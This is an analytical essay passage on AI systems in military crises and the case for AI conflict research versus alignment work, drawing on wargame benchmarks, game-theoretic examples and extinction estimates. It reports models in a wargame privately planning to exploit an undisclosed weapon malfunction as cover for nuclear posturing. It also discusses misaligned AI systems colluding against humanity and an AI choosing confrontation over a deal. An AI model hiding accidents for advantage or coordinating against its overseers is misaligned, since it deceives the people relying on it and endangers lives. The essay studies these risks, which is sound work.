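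The benchmark's most useful finding is that models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. A model gave the same answer in all five runs for only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of them, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and the most likely to recommend no escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

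The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on the wording. On average, they recommended a nuclear option 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. This difference is not necessarily a bias, since some states, such as Pakistan, do threaten early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. Sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike increased the rate significantly for three of the eight models, by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and about 4 each for GPT-5.2 and GLM.

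Jensen and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so the benchmark can show that one model is more forceful than another, or that it contradicts itself, but not that it gives worse advice than a general would. The multiple-choice format also excluded options such as private talks or a request for more information. When the researchers let models reject all the listed answers in a sample of the escalation questions, the models did so 19% of the time.

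### When a malfunction looks like a decision

Even two cautious governments could escalate if one mistook the other's malfunction for an attack. Suppose that a missile hits a base and the victim must decide whether to strike back. It expects to lose 100 if it ignores a deliberate attack, because more will follow, and 50 if it retaliates against what was really a malfunction. If p is the probability that the attack was deliberate, retaliation looks better whenever

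100 × p > 50 × (1 − p), which means p > 1/3.

The victim will therefore strike back even if it thinks a malfunction is more likely than an attack, for example at odds of 60 to 40. An apology helps little, because a deliberate attacker would also claim to have made a mistake. This is the same private information problem faced by the strong party that could not prove its strength by announcing it. AI could worsen the problem if it makes strange behaviour by weapons more common or harder to explain afterwards.

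Payne built this problem into the simulation. Whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the game had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with something more extreme, and only the side responsible knew that this was an accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games. That figure reflects the simulation's design rather than anything about real weapons, since at 10% per action, a game with 20 such actions has an 88% chance of at least one accident.

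The models' reactions are more revealing, because they could have publicly admitted an accident but sometimes privately considered how to benefit from it. Claude reasoned that an accident its rival didn't know about could provide cover for deliberate nuclear posturing. GPT-5.2 reasoned that an accident might help it by making it look unpredictable. Human leaders might be tempted in the same way, but a model trained or instructed to win may not try to clear up a misunderstanding.

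Lamparth and colleagues' wargame also included a malfunction, but they asked only the side whose weapon had misfired what to do next. The side that was hit has the harder decision, because it does not know what happened.

### The case that AI could steady a crisis

Human judgement under pressure is a low standard for AI systems to meet. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. O'Connor recounts that no AI was involved and that investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. A system that compared radar tracks with flight schedules in seconds might have prevented those deaths.

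Rivera and colleagues list the usual arguments for giving language models a role: they can process more information than people, work faster, help key officials communicate and perhaps respond less emotionally. Speed could also give leaders more time to think. If an attack is expected in fifteen minutes and staff need ten to assess the warning, the leader has five minutes to decide. A model that cut the assessment to one minute would leave the leader fourteen. Lamparth and colleagues add that cheap simulated wargames would let governments try many more ways of avoiding accidental escalation.

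The simulations offer some support for this view. When Payne's scenario included a warning of an imminent nuclear attack, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions. It reasoned that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on it could trigger the war Claude was trying to prevent. A good human adviser might have made the same argument. But Gemini launched an all-out attack by the fourth turn of a game with the same scenario, so the benefit depends on which model a government uses.

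It also depends on what commanders do with the time they save. According to Feldstein, armed forces have used AI targeting in Iran mainly to generate as many targets as possible, while whether faster strikes lead to victory has gone unanswered. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the American government on civilian casualties, told O'Connor that these casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can make those errors faster. Lewis thinks AI tools could help prevent civilian deaths, but says armed forces rarely ask for tools that do this.

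The best test of the optimistic case would be to give some experienced teams a model's advice, give others the same information without the advice, and compare their decisions. The four simulation studies instead measured what models choose by themselves, whereas most nuclear-armed states have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. Officials who routinely question a model's advice may prevent most of the damage from a harsh recommendation, but even a mild one may do harm if it replaces a warning from somebody who knows the region.

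### From simulated choices to the risk of war

Estimating the probability that AI advice will cause a war requires knowing how often serious crises arise, how often leaders consult a model during them, how much harsher its advice is than their staff's, how often they follow it, and how the other side responds. The simulations mainly provide evidence about how harsh the advice is, and only Lamparth and colleagues compared models with people in the same crisis. If two of the five quantities are each uncertain by a factor of ten, the final estimate is uncertain by a factor of a hundred. The result that 20 of 21 games turned nuclear should therefore not be read as a forecast.

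The evidence is much more useful for deciding how to test a system before using it. A model that gives a different answer when someone repeats the question, or becomes far more aggressive when given a deadline, has a defect that matters whatever the probability of war. A ministry should test the exact system it plans to use many times, with and without deadlines and with malfunctions on either side, and compare the results with its own staff's decisions. The need for such testing is a strong reason to research military AI, and it doesn't depend on any particular view about suffering.

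Much of this work concerns how one government checks its own AI adviser, and has little to do with bargaining between advanced systems. The exception is the work on malfunctions. A state that could prove its missile had misfired, perhaps by opening the weapon's records to inspection, would give its rival a reason not to retaliate, but it might also reveal how to defeat the weapon. Both sides face the problem of making such proof possible without revealing too much, which is close to the research on credible disclosure that Clifton proposed.

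## The extinction-focused case from war between great powers

On the extinction-focused view, the first priority is to prevent human extinction or an equally permanent collapse. People who hold this view have a reason to support AI conflict research if AI makes war between great powers more likely, such a war could cause either outcome, and research on cooperation can make it less likely. The great powers are the states with the largest economies and armed forces, such as the United States, China, Russia and India. Baumann named war between them as a danger all longtermists should want to avoid, but did not estimate how likely such a war is or how much difference research could make.

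### How a lead in AI could start a war

Clifton's example of a commitment problem was a state that expects to lose power and so attacks while it is still strong. A rival's lead in AI could put a state in that position. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 100 a year for two years. A war costs each side 10, and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. A has a 70% chance of winning now, but B is about to finish an AI system that will cut A's chance to 30% next year.

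If A fights now, it expects 130 (70% of 200, minus 10). If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole prize of 100 this year. Next year A would expect only 20 from a fight (30% of 100, minus 10), so B would have no reason to offer it more than 20. Peace is therefore worth at most 120 to A, so A attacks.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 130 | 50 |
| Peace, with B giving A only what it must next year | 120 | 80 |
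| Peace, with B keeping a promise to give A 35 next year | 135 | 65 |

Both sides would prefer the last row to a war. B would promise A 35 today, but next year it will have no reason to give A more than 20, and A knows this. The war happens even though neither side is misinformed or irrational.

Raising the losses from war does surprisingly little at first to make peace more attractive. If war causes each side losses of 20, fighting now is worth only 120 to A. But A's threat to fight next year is also weaker, so B needs to offer only 10, and peace is worth 110 to A. Peace becomes the better choice only when each side's losses exceed 40. Between two nuclear powers, the losses would normally be far higher, which is the main reason to doubt that a lead in AI would start a war.

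A must also be fairly sure that the shift is coming. If its chance of winning might instead stay at 70%, A does better to wait unless it thinks the shift is more than 75% likely. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, make a similar point about the United States. Some writers think advanced AI could give the country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the power to get its way in every kind of contest indefinitely. A rival might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. If the rival thinks each of these is 50% likely given the ones before it, it faces a one in eight chance of disaster. That may be too low to justify a war, but a state that fears for its survival has more to lose than one year's prize and might act on weaker evidence.

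*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to expect restraint. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's project, and it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a state might take that risk again if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Leaders are also taking the technology more seriously. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's proclamation that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

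*The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2025), lists the conditions under which a state could race to superintelligence without a significant risk of war. Its rivals would have to be unaware of how much superintelligence matters, unable to detect the project, or confident that they could still win. The project's size makes secrecy unlikely, and the more a government talks about winning, the less likely its rivals are to overlook the importance of superintelligence. That leaves a race close enough for rivals to believe they could win, which may reduce the temptation to attack but gives both sides a reason to neglect safety.

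AI could contribute to a war in less dramatic ways. Nobody can reliably measure a country's AI capabilities the way inspectors count missiles, so two governments may each believe that they would win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims and which the United States might defend. AI could also reduce the danger, for example by helping monitor arms agreements. The Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda from Oxford, lists the effect of AI on great-power war as an open question. The mechanisms are plausible, but nobody has measured how much they add to the risk.

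### Nuclear forces that might not survive

Nuclear weapons deter an attack only if enough of them would survive it. States therefore put some of their missiles on submarines and mobile launchers. Rendall and colleagues write that some analysts fear advanced AI could find these missiles, or run a missile defence that lets nothing through. A state that expected either development would resemble A, with a deterrent that works today but may not next year.

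A disarming strike would have to be almost perfect. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) reports that China has roughly 600 warheads and is on course for about 1,500 by 2035. Destroying 99% of 600 warheads would leave six, which could still devastate several cities. The same success rate against 1,500 would leave 15.

In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard even for superintelligence to overcome. AI might also help states protect their nuclear forces. These are good reasons to doubt that a disarming strike would succeed, but weaker reasons to doubt that fear of one could start a war. A government that wrongly believes its missiles are about to become vulnerable may still build more of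 them, keep them on higher alert, or fire early in a crisis.

### Sabotage, restraint and resilience

If the danger comes from one state pulling ahead in AI, its rivals could threaten to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), proposes a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to dominate the world through AI if it believed that its rivals would sabotage the project, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres.

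*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, disputes this. It argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. It also argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack.

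The lack of a threshold is especially dangerous because AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden, whereas a nuclear attack is unmistakable. Suppose a state reviews its rival's progress every month, and each time has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the rival is about to break away. Over five years, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 70%. If the state responds to a false alarm with sabotage, it might cause the war that the sabotage was supposed to prevent.

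Patell and Guest explore the opposite approach, in which the leading state makes a believable promise not to threaten its rivals' survival. This addresses the commitment problem directly, but ordinary promises are too weak. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gains from it. Other countries usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they could not punish a state that had become overwhelmingly powerful. Even a sincere government may change its mind or lose an election.

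Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would discourage aggression or make it impossible. They consider changes to the rules on who can start a war, instructions to AI models to respect other countries' sovereignty, and hardware that prevents a system from having certain capabilities. They conclude that a believable promise would be difficult to make if everyone knew that the United States was about to gain overwhelming power, but easier under realistic uncertainty. In the example, B would only have to bring A's estimate of the chance of a shift below 75%.

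A state could also prepare to live with a rival's lead. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-enabled weapons, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. If A could keep its chance of winning next year at 40% or more, it would have no reason to attack now. Resilience requires neither trust in the rival nor accurate intelligence about its laboratories, but it may be expensive, and the rival may mistake some of the preparations for plans to attack.

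### Automated nuclear threats

AI might also make nuclear blackmail easier. A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited prize is usually hard to believe because the other side could retaliate. A government could make the threat more believable by letting a machine carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz, whose experiments Payne cites, worry that a state could use full automation to protect a conquest. Even the Soviet Union's defensive Dead Hand system passed the launch decision to an officer in a bunker.

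Schwartz and Horowitz's *Out of the Loop* (2025) tested the idea with three surveys in Britain. In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In one version, President Putin would order the launch, and in the other, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack.

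| Sample | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did it make people more willing to back down? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | Yes, by about 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Yes | No significant difference |
| 117 Members of Parliament, October 2024 | No; the average estimate was about 39% in both versions | Yes; support for defying the threat was about 9 points lower |

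The 2023 survey stressed that a computer would make the final decision, and the later surveys left this out. The 2026 article states without qualification that automated threats were more credible and made people more willing to back down, but only the 2023 survey clearly supports both claims. The result for the MPs matters most, because they have more influence over a real decision. Puzzlingly, they were less willing to risk a nuclear launch even though they did not think one was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less certain of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, or found it easier to justify backing down from one.

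A survey cannot reproduce the pressure of an invasion, and Schwartz and Horowitz strongly advise against building such systems. But a government that is losing ground might accept the danger for even a modest advantage. If both sides built them, a faulty sensor could start a nuclear war that neither leader had chosen.

### Published estimates of war and extinction

The available estimates cover great-power war from all causes and do not isolate AI's contribution. Most of the estimates below come from *Great power war*, an assessment by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. *Great power war* also reports figures from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts.

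| Estimate of great-power war | Method | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, simple projection | Assumes that wars continue at the average rate of the past 500 years, about two a century | 80% over 80 years |
| 80,000 Hours, adjusted projection (2023) | Allows for the possibility that major wars have become rarer | 45% by 2100 |
| 80,000 Hours, overall judgement | Combines history, forecasts and current tensions | About one in three by 2050 |
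| Metaculus (March 2023) | Combines 1,640 predictions about a world war with more than 10 million deaths | 20% before 2050 |

These figures are reasonably close, given how little evidence there is. If the risk is constant, a 45% chance by 2100 implies about a 20% chance by 2050, so the overall judgement of one in three is somewhat more pessimistic than the adjusted projection. The Metaculus question is also much stricter, since a war between two great powers could kill far fewer than 10 million people.

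Estimates of the chance of nuclear war vary more. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, collect several estimates and give their own of around 3% over the next century. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5% over the same period. In 2019, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez combined estimates from experts and successful forecasters and got a 0.38% chance per year of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. If that rate lasted a century, the total chance would be about 32%.

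The disagreement is widest on extinction. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller fitted a statistical model to the number of soldiers killed in wars since 1816. It implies that each new war has at least a 1 in 3,300 chance of growing large enough to kill everyone. With 50 wars in the next century, the total chance of extinction would be about 1.5%. 80,000 Hours considers this too high, because the model extrapolates to a war more than 100 times as deadly as the Second World War, and leaders would have strong reasons to stop before then. In a discussion of *How bad could a war get*, one commenter saw no strong technological reason to think that the pattern of war deaths continues up to extinction.

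80,000 Hours also tried adding up the extinction risk from different weapons. It guessed that conventional, nuclear, biological, AI and future weapons each contribute about 0.005%, for a total of 0.025%, or 1 in 4,000. This is a sixtieth of the figure from Braumoeller's model. Its final range, 0.025% to 1% this century, mostly reflects uncertainty. If the chance of a great-power war is 45%, this range implies that such a war would have a 1 in 1,800 to 1 in 45 chance of causing extinction.

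Estimates of the risk from nuclear weapons alone differ by a factor of 100. 80,000 Hours puts the direct risk of an existential catastrophe from them over the next century at about 0.01%, and Ord at about 0.1%. *Risks from great power conflicts* (Tse, 2018) reports that academics at a conference in Oxford gave a 1% chance of extinction from nuclear war this century. These estimates are judgements, and there is no record of past extinctions to check them against.

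A war could also leave humanity too weak to survive a later catastrophe. Rodriguez estimated that smoke from a nuclear war between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects fewer deaths, though still billions, and some researchers doubt that the smoke would cool the climate so severely. The survivors would have fewer hospitals, laboratories and trading partners to help them face a pandemic. 80,000 Hours guesses that they would eventually rebuild, but that recovery could take a very long time.

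Rivalry between great powers can do damage without a war. States that fear each other may develop biological weapons, as the Soviet Union did after promising not to, or rush advanced AI into use before anyone knows how to control it. Ord put the existential risk from AI at 10% over a century. If great power rivalry accounts for a tenth of that, it adds one percentage point, as much as the top of 80,000 Hours' range for direct extinction through war. For someone with an extinction-focused view, the effect of rivalry on AI safety may therefore be a stronger reason to care about relations between great powers than the risk of direct extinction through war.

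### An argument that does not depend on the far future

A government can take these risks seriously without an extinction-focused view. Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think the usual longtermist argument is too demanding. If the loss of all future generations matters overwhelmingly, a government should be willing to impose huge sacrifices on living people for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction, which few voters would accept.

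Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people will pay for their own safety. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to reduce their risk of death by 1 in 10,000, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so economists value a life saved at $10 million. If a catastrophe would kill 340 million people, about the population of the United States, reducing its probability by 1 in 10,000 would save 34,000 expected lives, worth $340 billion. This calculation gives no weight to people not yet born.

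Shulman and Thornley estimate the value of a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. With fewer than 9 billion people in the world, each American would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe. The package would therefore save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

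Because the benefits come later than the costs, Shulman and Thornley discount them by 7% a year for ten years, which leaves $646 billion. About 80% of this, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today. The package passes the test even though the calculation excludes everyone in other countries. With a more typical value for a life, a 3% discount rate and a 0.5-point reduction in risk, which Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

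The result depends on the assumed reduction in risk. Under the cautious assumptions, the package would fail if it reduced the risk by less than about 0.06 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley defend a figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking readers to imagine many possible versions of the world and suggesting the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand. That seems plausible for a package this large, but it is an appeal to intuition.

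The argument is also hard to apply to one small research programme. At $10 million a life, preventing 340 million deaths is worth $3,400 trillion. A programme that cost $100 million would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of the catastrophe by 1 in 34 million. Nobody could tell whether a project on bargaining between AI systems had achieved that. Many other projects could pass the same test, so the argument gives a government a reason to spend more on preventing catastrophes but no way to choose which research to fund.

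### Whether research on AI agents would prevent a war

Choosing between projects requires comparing how much each would reduce the danger, and the case for AI conflict research is weakest on this point. Suppose the chance of extinction through war is within 80,000 Hours' range, AI accounts for a fifth of that chance, and research on cooperation would prevent 1% of the wars AI would otherwise cause. The research would then reduce the risk of extinction by between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 50,000. In a world of 8 billion people, that is worth between 4,000 and 160,000 expected lives, a good return on a modest budget. But the 1% figure is invented, and there is no better one in published studies.

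Diplomacy and nuclear policy act on the danger more directly. Shulman and Thornley's list includes taking American land-based missiles off hair-trigger alert, keeping AI out of the systems that control nuclear weapons, promising not to launch cyberattacks on other states' nuclear command systems, and talking more with Russia and China. They expect their nuclear measures to cost at most about $10 billion in total over a decade. They budget up to the same amount for research on AI alignment, how models work, and AI governance. None of these measures requires a theory of how AI agents bargain.

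The five kinds of work that 80,000 Hours most wants to see are also mainly about policy, such as building expertise on relations between the United States and China, managing crises, and controlling weapons of mass destruction. Scholars disagree about when deterrence succeeds, and some argue that larger nuclear arsenals have made wars between great powers less likely but smaller conflicts more likely. 80,000 Hours guesses that reducing the chance of conflict is at least ten times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. Easing tensions could reduce the danger from all five kinds of weapon at once, but if it is ten times harder, the same effort would still do only half as much good. This counts against broad diplomacy as well as research on AI agents, and favours narrower measures such as those on Shulman and Thornley's list.

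Perry World House, a policy centre at the University of Pennsylvania, gives another reason to start with governments. In a 2026 paper, it argues that AI affects military power mainly through the organisations that adopt it, and less through any single model's capabilities. Armed forces absorb new technology slowly, so an agreement reached now could remain relevant for years. The centre sees more room for agreement on AI and nuclear weapons than on many other nuclear questions, even though the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces expired in February. If the centre is right, a diplomat who understands both AI and nuclear weapons may do more to prevent a war than a better-behaved AI negotiating program, which governments may never use for such decisions.

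Technical research can help most when states want an agreement but cannot trust each other to keep it. Rendall and colleagues note that advanced AI might allow countries to make binding commitments. In the example with A and B, a reliable way to bind B to its promise of 35 would prevent the war. Clifton's agenda covers how AI systems could make such promises believable, and Patell and Guest's proposals for hardware and model instructions raise a similar problem for states. A government that can tell its AI to respect a rival's sovereignty can also delete the instruction, so the rival would need some way to inspect the system and detect changes, which diplomats cannot provide alone.

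Clifton's warning that such research could also strengthen threats applies here, because an automated nuclear threat is also a binding commitment. An extinction-focused funder would so have reason to favour tools for verifying promises of restraint over general methods for making commitments irreversible. These tools would help only if governments agreed to use them, so the funder would need to pay for work by diplomats and nuclear specialists as well as computer scientists.

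## The case for putting ordinary alignment work first

Someone who fears extinction may agree that AI could help cause a war and still prefer to fund ordinary alignment work, which tries to make a single AI system do what the people in charge of it want. Alignment work and AI conflict research need many of the same researchers. Supporters of alignment work think it should come first because an AI system that escaped human control could kill everyone even if it had no rival to fight.

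### Indifference as the likelier danger

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection to Clifton's agenda in 2020. Shah thought the agenda made sense for people who believe that s-risks are far worse than extinction. Like Clifton, he thought conflict and carried-out threats were the most plausible causes of suffering on a vast scale, and he saw little reason to expect an AI system to be immoral rather than indifferent. But he expected other safety research to do more good on other moral views, even those that count s-risks as worse than extinction but not overwhelmingly worse. He thought an AI system that doesn't care about people was a more likely failure, and one that technical work could address more easily.

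The case for prioritizing conflict research depends heavily on how much worse than extinction one considers vast suffering, as a rough calculation illustrates. Shah has estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from failed intent alignment if nobody concerned with the long-term future intervenes. Suppose that conflict between AI systems has a 1.8% chance of causing extinction and a 0.2% chance of causing vast suffering through threats, and that a given budget would remove the same fraction of either danger. If the suffering is twice as bad as extinction, the danger from conflict counts as 2.2 points (1.8 + 2 × 0.2), against 10 for failed alignment. Conflict research takes priority only if the suffering is more than 41 times as bad as extinction.

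The figures for conflict are invented, and the assumption about budgets matters as much as the moral weights. If the same money removed five times as large a share of the danger from conflict, perhaps because so few people had worked on it, conflict research would be the better use of that money even if the suffering were only twice as bad. Shah thought ordinary alignment work was more tractable than conflict research, but offered this as a personal impression.

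Shah later softened the objection after a commenter pointed out that many alignment schemes keep a person in the loop, so it matters when people come to believe an AI system's commitments. He still wouldn't recommend working on that question, but he rewrote his opinion to avoid implying that the agenda was useless for everything except s-risks. He continued to expect other technical safety research to do more good unless s-risks completely dwarf extinction, now arguing that such research can target the indifferent AI system more directly. He added that the agenda could be quite important for strategy research, which studies how the arrival of advanced AI might unfold and what to do about it, though he said he wasn't an expert in that field. His objection therefore applies mainly to Clifton's technical work on bargaining and commitment, and much less to the questions about governance and the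 distribution of power.

### Capable systems might cooperate without help

Advanced AI systems may also avoid conflict without research aimed at preventing it. Allan Dafoe, who helped establish cooperative AI as a field, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI systems will be extremely good at cooperating with one another. The idea is reasonable, though naming it did not commit Dafoe to it. Fighting wastes resources, so a more intelligent system has a reason to avoid it, and may be able to do so in ways that people cannot, such as by opening its code to inspection. Clifton agrees that superintelligent agents will often find ways to cooperate.

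*AI 2027*, a forecast from 2025, describes American and Chinese AI systems jointly designing a new system, Consensus-1, whose first purpose is to enforce a treaty between them. If both sides could verify the design, neither would need to trust the other's promises. The hard part would then be verification, since each side would have to be sure that the other had not hidden something in the new system before handing over power to it.

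Even if the hypothesis is true, it may be bad for people, because it concerns how well AI systems cooperate with each other. Several misaligned systems that cooperated very well could combine against humanity, whereas people might be able to turn systems that distrusted each other against one another. In a debate about these priorities that began in 2020, one participant said that if alignment is flawed, it might be better for AI systems to be bad at coordinating. This is a strong point for the sceptics. Someone focused on extinction could reasonably worry that research on cooperation between AI systems will do harm until alignment is secure.

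### When conflict research would make a difference

In 2022 Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni tried to make the disagreement more precise. In a series for the Center on Long-Term Risk, they set out two conditions for technical work on conflict to help. Capable AI systems must sometimes fail to avoid costly conflict, and intent alignment must be either insufficient or unnecessary for reducing it. Conflict research can help when alignment succeeds but isn't sufficient to reduce conflict, or when alignment fails but isn't necessary to reduce it. If alignment is both sufficient and necessary, researchers should work on alignment instead.

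The series covers only conflict that none of the people behind the AI systems would endorse after reflection, so it excludes a war that a government deliberately orders its AI to fight.

Even capable AI systems might fail to avoid conflict if they are spiteful. In an overview for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton lists several ways in which evolution may have favoured spite in humans. Harming others can punish rule-breakers, show a willingness to accept losses, weaken competitors, or benefit one's own group at outsiders' expense. Training AI systems to compete with each other might create similar pressures.

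Spite narrows the room for a deal. In the earlier dispute over a prize of 100, each side expected 30 from a fight and so accepted any share of at least 30. Suppose that each also loses *s* points of satisfaction for every point the other side gains. The smallest share that each will accept then becomes

(30 + 70*s*) / (1 + *s*).

With *s* at 0.5, each side refuses anything below 43.3, and the range of acceptable splits shrinks from 40 points to about 13. With *s* at 1, both accept only an even split. Above that, no split satisfies both, and both sides prefer to fight. Greater intelligence would not help them avoid it. People who care only about extinction have reason to worry about such a fight if it could kill bystanders. But spite is a defect in a system's goals, so alignment researchers can reasonably treat it as part of their subject.

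Intelligent agents can also end up in a conflict that all of them want to avoid, because they hold different beliefs about each other. In the threat game from Clifton's agenda, a target that gives in loses 5, and a target that refuses loses 10 if the threatener follows through. The target should refuse if it thinks the chance of follow-through is below 50%. Suppose the threatener has bound itself to follow through and assumes the target knows this, but the target puts the chance at 30%. The target then refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and both lose.

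Clifton expects that even highly intelligent agents could differ this much, since the same evidence may fit many models of a rival, and rivals have reasons to hide information. The Center has studied one remedy, collaborative game specification, in which the agents first agree on a mathematical description of their dispute, including the probabilities, and then bargain on that basis. This may only move the argument earlier, because each side will prefer the description that favours it. A failed threat between armed states could kill a great many people, so the danger does not depend on outcomes worse than extinction.

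The best example of alignment not being enough to prevent a catastrophic war is a version of the flash war that a participant described in a 2021 debate. Leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they mistakenly believe the systems are very good at them. The systems recommend hair-trigger commitments and sincerely advise that these will keep the peace. When the two sides' commitments conflict, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide that they are safer leaving the systems in charge. The war ends in extinction or permanent collapse, even though every system was trying to serve its own side throughout.

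Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the cost-benefit case for preventing catastrophes, doubted that leaders would delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected that an AI system powerful enough to control nuclear weapons without human direction would forecast the risk reasonably well and tell its owners.

The other participant replied that leaders might see a system excel in many fields and assume it was equally good at avoiding war. If leaders did judge its competence correctly, that might be only because researchers had already developed ways to test how AI systems handle conflict. This is a good answer because part of Shulman's optimism depends on work that a strict alignment-first policy would postpone.

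The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that aligned systems could misunderstand the preferences that matter for cooperation. For example, a government might accept a somewhat worse deal to avoid a small risk of war, while its AI negotiator assumes the government wants the best deal on average. Normally the negotiator could ask the government what it prefers, but a catastrophe might leave nobody able to correct the mistake.

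Some people who think alignment is achievable share this worry. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd expects that developers can make AI systems follow the intentions of particular people. Herd thinks humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems under different governments, but not indefinitely, unless the systems find ways to coordinate that no human has thought of. This argument does not depend on an outcome worse than extinction, so it is the part of the case most useful to people who do not put suffering first.

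Researchers might be able to make an AI system less dangerous in a conflict even if they fail to align it. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni suggest coarse changes to training that would discourage spite or risk-seeking. These changes would have to take effect early, before the system understood its training well enough to do what its developers wanted just to get through it.

This condition most directly concerns outcomes worse than extinction. If a misaligned AI system is going to kill everyone, making it less spiteful won't prevent extinction. But it could keep the system from tormenting the minds that exist after humanity has lost control, which matters a great deal to someone who fears vast suffering.

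One possible exception is that research on bargaining could save lives without solving alignment, if a misaligned AI system would do better by making a deal with people than by attacking them. But *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models this choice, and in the model a sufficiently capable AI system that plans far enough ahead will choose confrontation unless people have either strong alignment or institutional measures to prevent it. The paper mainly recommends better alignment techniques, though institutional measures could include changing the system's incentives. The model excludes cases with several AI systems or several groups of humans, so it cannot show whether having several of either would make a deal more or less likely.

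Shah could accept that all of this is possible without changing his priorities. Clifton and his co-authors acknowledge that the real disagreement is likely to be quantitative. It is about how probable and how large such conflicts are, and how much researchers would achieve by working on them compared with working on alignment.

### Leaving the work to AI assistants

Researchers could also take AI conflict seriously and still postpone work on it. If alignment succeeds first, people will have capable AI assistants that understand bargaining better than anyone does now, and these assistants could design more cooperative successors. Shulman made a version of this argument about experiments with groups of learning agents. He thought aligned systems could do that work once they were smart enough, and that the more important coordination problems would arise earlier, between the humans developing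 AI.

Clifton agrees that people with aligned, superhuman assistants would be better placed to solve the problem. He gives five reasons to start anyway.

One reason to work on AI conflict now is that alignment may fail early, in which case the helpful AI assistants would never arrive. Even then, work done now could prevent the worst results, such as AI systems that carry out threats or value suffering for its own sake. Like the argument that alignment is not necessary, this one appeals mainly to people who fear outcomes worse than extinction.

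Another reply is that the first aligned systems will face a bargaining problem when they help design their successors. Before anybody has asked for advice about bargaining, each side's assistant might build a successor with fixed demands, like the two that each insisted on 60%. People therefore need to understand bargaining well enough to recognise a choice that would rule out later agreement. This is probably Clifton's best reply, since it applies even if alignment succeeds. But it supports only a modest amount of research, because knowing which decisions to leave open takes less work than solving the whole problem.

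Clifton also doubts that developers will move gradually from limited AI helpers to more powerful systems. Competition might push them to build a very capable system right away, leaving humans to do most of the thinking about safety themselves. This is a reason to work on bargaining early, but it is at least as good a reason to work on alignment early, so it does little to show which should come first.

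Even if the assistants do arrive, fast-moving competition may leave little time for them to study anything. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom AlgorithmWatch quotes in a 2025 position paper, make the same point about advanced AI in general. They argue that some problems will appear before superintelligence can help, and that some solutions take a long time to prepare. How much this supports Clifton's argument depends on the solution. An assistant might work out a theorem about commitments in an afternoon, but rival governments could need years to agree on a standard for inspecting each other's systems.

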